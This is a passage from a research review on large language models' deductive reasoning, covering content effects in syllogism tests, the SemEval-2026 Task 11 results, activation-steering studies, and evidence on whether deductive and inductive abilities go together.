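Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, found that models departed further from the human pattern. They gave 350 selection-task problems to four models with about 7 billion parameters each. Like people, the models did best on social rules, such as needing a licence to drive, but they solved only about 30% of these problems. Chance is about 17%, and people in earlier studies solved over 70%. Whether a rule was familiar made no detectable difference. When Seals and Shalin swapped the two halves of a rule, the models did worse on social rules than on other rules, which human results don't predict. Describing the cards more fully changed which problems the models solved but didn't improve their overall accuracy.

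These models were small even for 2023, and their scores were so close to chance that there was little reasoning for the content to help or hinder. The study is better evidence that a human-like average can hide a pattern unlike that of humans than that models in general reason in their own way.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a workshop that runs competitions in language processing, held a 2026 contest on content effects. The organisers released 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost equally among the four cells, and used 191 others for the main English test. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. Further contests added irrelevant premises or extended the task to 12 languages.

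The ranking used a combined score, with accuracy and content effect both in percentage points:

combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A perfect system scores 100. The made-up model above would score 80 ÷ (1 + ln 21), or about 20, while a model with 80% in every cell would score 80.

The contest calculates the content effect slightly differently from the formula given earlier. It ignores the direction of each difference, and half of the score comes from accuracy gaps between valid and invalid arguments, so it also penalises a general habit of answering "invalid". In an extreme case, one version of the system in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) got about 98% of the invalid arguments right but only about 52% of the valid ones, with little difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Its content effect was 26 under the contest's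 formula but would be about −2 points under the earlier one.

At least nine teams had perfect scores in the main English contest. Below them, the ranking is close to meaningless. Two teams that made one mistake in 191 (99.48% accuracy) scored 57.68, while a team that made four (97.91%) scored 95.81, evidently because its mistakes fell evenly across the cells and cancelled out. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports a simulation in which a system with 98% accuracy and no content bias still shows a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, enough to cut its score by more than half. Only four entries had a content effect too large to be due to chance.

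At least two of the perfect scores came from systems that used a language model to parse each argument and a lookup table to determine whether it was valid. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters, as in "All B are A", and a program then looked up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of table.

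How much this helped depended on the model. Gemini 3 Flash was 98.43% accurate on its own, so the table corrected only a handful of answers, although it raised the combined score from 46 to 100. The UFAL-CUNI team used Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, to translate arguments into formulas for a theorem prover. On 500 of the training items, the prover raised accuracy from 84% to 96% and cut the content effect from 14.7 points to 2.3. When Qwen3 4B judged the formulas itself, its accuracy was 79% and its content effect was 20 points. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so the translation hadn't removed the content.

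The lopsided system described above used a language model to translate each argument for a logic solver. The model mistranslated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No humans are made of glass", and the solver correctly rejected the resulting argument. Such errors nearly always turn a valid argument into an invalid one, since few accidental changes produce a new valid form. Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used the solver only when five language-model classifiers split three to two. In cross-validation on the training items, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

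Training can also reduce the reliance on content. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the named things in the training arguments with placeholders and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result, which reached 96.34%. The Habib_TAZ team, which had perfect scores in two of the other contests, lists "synthetic training" as part of its method in the title of *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). Some top scores may therefore not have come from a lookup table.

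Some apparent content effects were problems with the answer key. Muhamad and colleagues give an example of what they call plausibility bias, in which Gemini was given the premises that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle. It accepted the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes, which the key marks as invalid. But the organisers assumed existential import, which here means that at least one bike exists, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The UFAL-CUNI team found an argument of the same form and attributed its label to the traditional rules for what counts as a syllogism. The argument breaks those rules but follows logically, so a model that calls it valid has reasoned correctly. The team also traced 10 of its system's 21 errors on training items to plainly wrong labels, and counted only two as clear mistakes by the system.

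### What happens inside the network

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They used 1,280 syllogisms and ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives the content effects for five of these models, in percentage points, when they answered immediately and when they were prompted to reason step by step.

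| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.4 |

When answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with an unbelievable one. Writing out the reasoning reduced the effect of believability in all ten models except Qwen3-32B, which showed little of it to begin with.

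To find a "direction" for validity, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered. They averaged the activations over all the arguments the model called valid, then subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a long list of numbers that points from "invalid" towards "valid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true or false.

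Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, the validity direction had a similarity of −0.17 to 0.13 with the directions for two other concepts, including whether a request is harmless.

Shifting activations along one direction also changed the other judgment. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the plausibility direction to activations in late layers, models switched their answers from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The validity direction also changed answers about what is true. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where such a shift reversed more than three quarters of the answers.

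This is strong evidence that the two judgments share a mechanism, but it is less clear what they share. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so the common direction might represent approval in general, which the comparison with harmlessness only partly rules out. Some of the overlap also comes from the method. The researchers sorted arguments by the model's own answers, and a biased model calls more of the believable ones valid, so the "validity" direction will include some difference in believability. In Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers on the test items, about two thirds of the arguments it called valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid.

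Alignment between the directions can't fully explain the bias, because they were about as closely aligned when models reasoned step by step, even though the bias had mostly gone. Across models and prompts, a similarity higher by 0.1 was associated with a content effect about 6 points larger, while answering immediately instead of reasoning first added about 19 points.

To separate the two judgments, the researchers subtracted the average activation on truth questions from the average on validity questions, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, meaning its mistakes depended much less on whether the content was believable, but its accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The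 96.7% may be a copying error, because the paper's main results give the same figure for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also picked the layer that gave the best results, which tends to make the method look more effective than it is.

### Is it a mistake to use background belief?

Outside a logic class, most people would judge an argument by whether its premises and conclusion are true as well as whether the conclusion follows. In one of their prompts, Bertolazzi and colleagues asked about "logical soundness", and textbooks call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. By that definition, a model could justifiably reject a valid argument because it includes the false claim that songbirds are fish. But the prompt also defined "valid" as logically correct, so the false claim doesn't justify rejecting the argument.

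The debiasing result gives this view some support. The added vector was the same for every argument, so it carried no information about which ones were valid. What it did carry was the difference between being asked about validity and being asked about truth. If pushing a model towards the first question removes most of the bias, the model may have been partly answering the second. (The prompts also differed in other ways, since only the validity questions had premises.)

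Belief can also help a reasoner who understands the question but is unsure of the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises, which makes their conclusions true. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 80% of the valid arguments a model has read had believable conclusions, compared with 50% of the invalid ones. A model that gives a new argument even odds of being valid should raise its estimate to about 62% if the conclusion is believable. On this account, content effects should shrink as the logic gets easier or the model works through more of the steps, and they mostly do. Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect on the simple comparisons, and step-by-step reasoning removes most of the effect on syllogisms.

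Neither defence makes the answers right. The main prompt in the activation study tells the model to say "valid" if the conclusion logically follows from the premises and "invalid" otherwise, so the question is clearly about validity, not truth. Qwen2.5-32B still had a content effect of 34.8 points. The step-by-step prompt defines validity in the same words, so the drop to 9.5 points probably came from working through the argument, not from understanding the question better. Guessing from belief also doesn't help in a four-cell test, because a believable conclusion is no more likely to be valid than an unbelievable one. A single prompt doesn't show this, but the model can judge validity without it, using only the argument it is given.

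Judging the strength of an inductive argument requires background beliefs. For example, whether finding an enzyme in one crow is evidence that ravens have it depends on what else is known about birds. A low content effect is therefore desirable only when a model is asked whether an argument is valid. A model that passed the four-cell test by disregarding everything it knows might do badly if asked how strongly the premises of the same arguments support their conclusions.

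## Whether deductive and inductive performance go together

A model that is good at deduction might also be good at induction because both draw on the same ability, or only because more capable models tend to do better at everything. Researchers have looked for a link by comparing scores on the two kinds of test, training a model on one kind and testing it on the other, and examining what happens inside the network.

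### Pooled scores

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction, collected accuracy figures from three earlier papers. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The survey also plotted abductive accuracy against deductive or inductive accuracy for the same model and method. In most of the comparisons with deduction, deductive accuracy was high and abductive accuracy was below 50%. The comparisons with induction were fewer and showed no clear trend.

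Salimi and colleagues conclude that strong deduction doesn't reliably imply strong abduction. But their plot of deductive and abductive scores mainly shows that the abductive tests were harder. If every student scored 40 points lower in physics than in history, the students who did best in history would still do best in physics. The survey also doesn't plot deduction against induction, and it compares only models from 2024 or earlier. Salimi and colleagues' main criticism, that few studies test the same models on different kinds of reasoning under the same conditions, is fair.

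One of the survey's three sources is a later version of an early evaluation of all three kinds. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, sorted existing datasets by type and put only two under induction. One of these, bAbI-16, asks for an animal's colour, given the colours of others of its kind. The other, CLUTRR, asks how two people in a story are related. GPT-4 scored 91% on the first and 33% on the second. A third dataset, bAbI-15, is deductive and asks, for example, what Winona the mouse is afraid of, given what mice fear. The accuracy figures for seven models, without worked examples in the prompt, give these correlations:

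| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| bAbI-15 (deduction) and bAbI-16 (induction) | 0.96 |
| bAbI-15 (deduction) and CLUTRR (induction) | 0.39 |
| bAbI-16 (induction) and CLUTRR (induction) | 0.37 |

Seven models are too few for the exact values to mean much. Still, deduction and induction appear to go together almost perfectly when induction is measured with bAbI-16, but only weakly at best when it is measured with CLUTRR. The two bAbI tests share a format of short, simple sentences, which may affect scores more than the kind of reasoning does. Calling CLUTRR inductive is also debatable, since anyone who knows the rule can deduce that a mother's brother is an uncle.

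Which kinds of reasoning models do best and worst on depends on the dataset. Models did worst on induction in the existing datasets, but generally best on it in a new set that Xu and colleagues built with neutral content. The prompt also affected the gap between deduction and induction. On the new set, ChatGPT scored 85.2% on deduction and 15.1% on induction with no worked example, but 69.1% and 68.6% with one.

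### Better models are better at most things

Scores on two tests can be correlated just because some models are better overall, even if the tests have nothing else in common. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying causes of many scores, to 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a correlation above 0.76 with that factor, so the factor alone should produce a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

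Deduction seems to follow the same pattern. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 12 models' accuracy on syllogisms with their positions on LMArena, a ranking based on people's preferences between answers. Higher-ranked models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.825. If scores on an inductive test correlated equally strongly with LMArena, they would have a correlation of about 0.68 with syllogism accuracy even if the two tests had nothing in common beyond the models' general quality.

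Other analyses have found more than one factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found several distinct skills in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that separated the abilities of 29 models into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although comprehension and reasoning still correlated at 0.51. The number of factors depends partly on which tasks and models are analysed.

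Haznitrama and colleagues also have some evidence that a model's ability to find rules can be separate from its general quality. In Raven's matrices, the solver works out the pattern in a grid of figures and fills the empty cell. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but only at 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. The 0.87 correlation comes from just six models, and it may reflect a shared need to interpret grids rather than induction.

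A study can also miss a real link. If every model scores close to 100% on deduction, those scores vary too little to show a correlation with induction scores. Including only models of similar quality causes a milder form of the same problem. Tests with few questions add noise, which lowers any correlation.

### Four kinds of reasoning in one invented world

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by generating all its questions from the same invented stories, in which objects pass between relatives. The deductive task is to track an object, for instance to say who has it at the end. The abductive task is to recover a missing event or starting fact. For induction, the model infers a rule about family relations from examples, and for analogy it transfers a relation from one pair of people to another.

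The correlation between deductive and inductive scores is 0.59, calculated from the results for 18 existing models. An answer counted as correct only if the working also matched the expected steps. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Three models (Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1) led on both tasks, and leaving them out lowers the correlation to 0.36. Some of the others scored much higher on one task than the other. Qwen2.5-72B scored 14.5% on deduction and 68.9% on induction, while QwQ-32B scored 59.4% and 27.0%.

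Deduction and abduction had a correlation of 0.74, even though no model exceeded 27% on abduction. Abduction is much harder, but models that are better at deduction tend to be better at abduction too, which a comparison of medians can't show. Induction and analogy had a correlation of 0.90. The tasks within each pair share their material, since deduction and abduction concern objects changing hands, while induction and analogy concern families. Deduction and induction differ in material as well as in kind of reasoning, so their lower correlation may have little to do with the reasoning.

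### Training on one kind and testing on another

Training experiments compare a model with the same model before training, so differences in general quality between models can't explain their results. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on one kind of symbolic problem at a time. The deduction problems give logical formulas and ask for truth values that make them all true. The induction problems ask for the next number in a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The pattern here is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3, so the answer is 106. The abduction problems give rules and a goal, and ask which truth values would make the goal true.

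Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, acted as teachers by writing worked solutions. Each student learned from each teacher by four training methods, for a total of 16 runs per kind of reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged across the four methods.

| Student | Teacher | Deduction training: deduction | Deduction training: induction | Induction training: induction | Induction training: deduction |
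|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | +18 | +4 | +24 | −1 |
| Llama | Qwen | +42 | +3 | +38 | +14 |
| Qwen | Llama | −39 | −3 | −6 | −20 |
| Qwen | Qwen | +8 | −1 | −7 | −18 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, followed by induction and then abduction, and they call deduction a "universal donor". They base this on the number of runs that improved. Deduction training improved deduction in 12 of the 16 runs, and in nine of those 12 it also improved induction. But the improvements in induction were at most 8 points, and with only 100 test questions of each kind, many of them could be due to chance. Averaged over all 16 runs, deduction training raised inductive accuracy by less than one point. Induction training improved deduction in only seven runs, but it produced the largest gain in either direction, 21 points in Llama's deduction.

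The teacher seems to have mattered more than the kind of reasoning. Llama's deduction improved in every run where it learned induction from Qwen's solutions, and it improved even more, by 22 points on average, when it learned abduction from Qwen. When Llama learned either one from Llama's solutions, its deduction stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Qwen was a much more accurate teacher, and its induction and abduction solutions were on average over four times as long as Llama's. Llama may therefore have learned a general habit, such as working through a problem more fully, rather than a skill specific to induction or abduction.

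The students also took five tests in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and logic questions. Qwen's best run used deduction training and raised its average from 68.4% to 71.0%. Llama's best run used abduction training and raised its average from 55.4% to 59.2%. Abduction training also produced the paper's headline gain of 14.6 points, on a single test about explanations. Across all 16 runs, however, the average was 60.0% after deduction training, 60.6% after induction and 60.4% after abduction, all slightly below the students' average of 61.9% without training. The paper's order of effectiveness therefore depends on which runs are compared.

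It is also hard to tell from other training studies whether a gain is specific to one kind of reasoning. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on logic tasks improved a model's results on a category called cognition by 13.3%, and interprets this as better pattern recognition. But training on games improved the same category by 13.1%, so the logic result is not good evidence that deduction helps induction.

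Zhu and colleagues trained a small model of 107 million parameters from scratch, then varied how long and how cluttered the stories were in its later training. Gains in deduction and abduction tended to rise together, as did gains in induction and analogy, but gains in deduction and induction were only weakly linked. Every version of the training included all four kinds of reasoning in the same proportions, with 14 times as many deductive problems as inductive ones. The result therefore shows which kinds of reasoning respond to the same stories, but it doesn't show whether practice on one improves another.

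### Instructions and examples inside the network

Two skills could share parts of the network even if their scores don't rise together. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for shared parts by giving a model the same task in two ways. One prompt showed example pairs (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris), and the other gave an instruction to map a country to its capital. Both prompts ended with Egypt, for which the right answer is Cairo.

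Their method examines attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. The researchers first recorded each head's average output on prompts that the model answered correctly. They then altered the prompts so that the examples no longer revealed the task, for example by shuffling the capitals. With these altered prompts, they put the recorded output of one head at a time back into the network and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The heads that increased this probability most carry information about the task.

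Adding up the recorded outputs of the top 20 heads gives a "function vector", a list of numbers that represents the task. If the vector works, adding it to the network makes the model do the task without being told what it is. Vectors from instructions worked, raising accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 simple tasks.

The vectors for instructions and examples came from mostly different attention heads. Their top 20 heads had 7 in common in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the two Llama-3.1-8B models, far more than chance, since two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. Using both vectors together usually worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding one of them twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the stronger intervention.

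The overlap also isn't symmetrical, since heads found with instructions were more useful for building a vector from examples than heads found with examples were for building one from instructions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from examples is more basic to these models, and that later training adds a partly separate mechanism for instructions.

A list of the top 20 heads may understate what instructions and examples have in common, because the effect of instructions was weaker and spread over more heads. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. The bigger limitation here is that the tasks involve very little deduction or induction. A model that sees three countries with their capitals only has to recognise a familiar task, and it then recalls that Egypt's capital is Cairo, as it does when given instructions. The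 experiment compares two ways of telling a model what to do, which is one part of the difference between applying a stated rule and finding an unfamiliar one.

Salimi and colleagues say it is still largely unknown what distinguishes abduction from deduction or induction inside a network. Bertolazzi and colleagues found overlapping directions for validity and plausibility, but this doesn't answer the question, because those directions concern judgments of truth rather than the search for a rule.

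### What a decisive study would hold fixed

The three kinds of evidence are compatible with a partial link, but none confirms it. Deductive and inductive scores tend to rise together about as much as models' general quality would predict. Training on one kind of task sometimes helps with the other, but not reliably, and the teacher's way of working may explain the largest gains. Models use some of the same attention heads for instructions and examples, but the tasks tested are too simple to reveal much about reasoning.

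A better study could start from the same-rule design that O'Brien and colleagues used with altered arithmetic. In that design, the model applies the rule in both conditions, which would by itself create a correlation between the two scores. An interpreter could remove this overlap. For the deduction score, the model would apply a rule stated in the prompt. For the induction score, the model would write the rule and the interpreter would run it on new inputs.

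*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) instead uses a single task, TransGrid, in which the model must find the actions that turn one board into another. Longer sequences of actions need more deduction, and sequences that combine more rules need more induction. The paper also scores how much abduction each problem needs. Testers could therefore raise the demand for one kind of reasoning while keeping the format and subject the same. They would have to vary the demands independently, because a longer sequence also has room for more rules.

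Either design would need to give the same large set of models a third test of similar difficulty that involves neither kind of reasoning, such as recalling facts. If deduction and induction are specifically linked, models that score higher on one than their recall score predicts should also score higher than predicted on the other. Each test would also need to be repeated to measure how much of the variation is noise.

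The same control would make the other two kinds of evidence more informative. In a training study, one group of models would learn deduction and another would learn an unrelated skill, with the same teacher and solutions of the same length. The results would suggest that deduction and induction share something only if the first group then did better on induction. Researchers could also disable the attention heads that matter most for applying stated rules, then check whether this harms the model's ability to find rules more than its recall.
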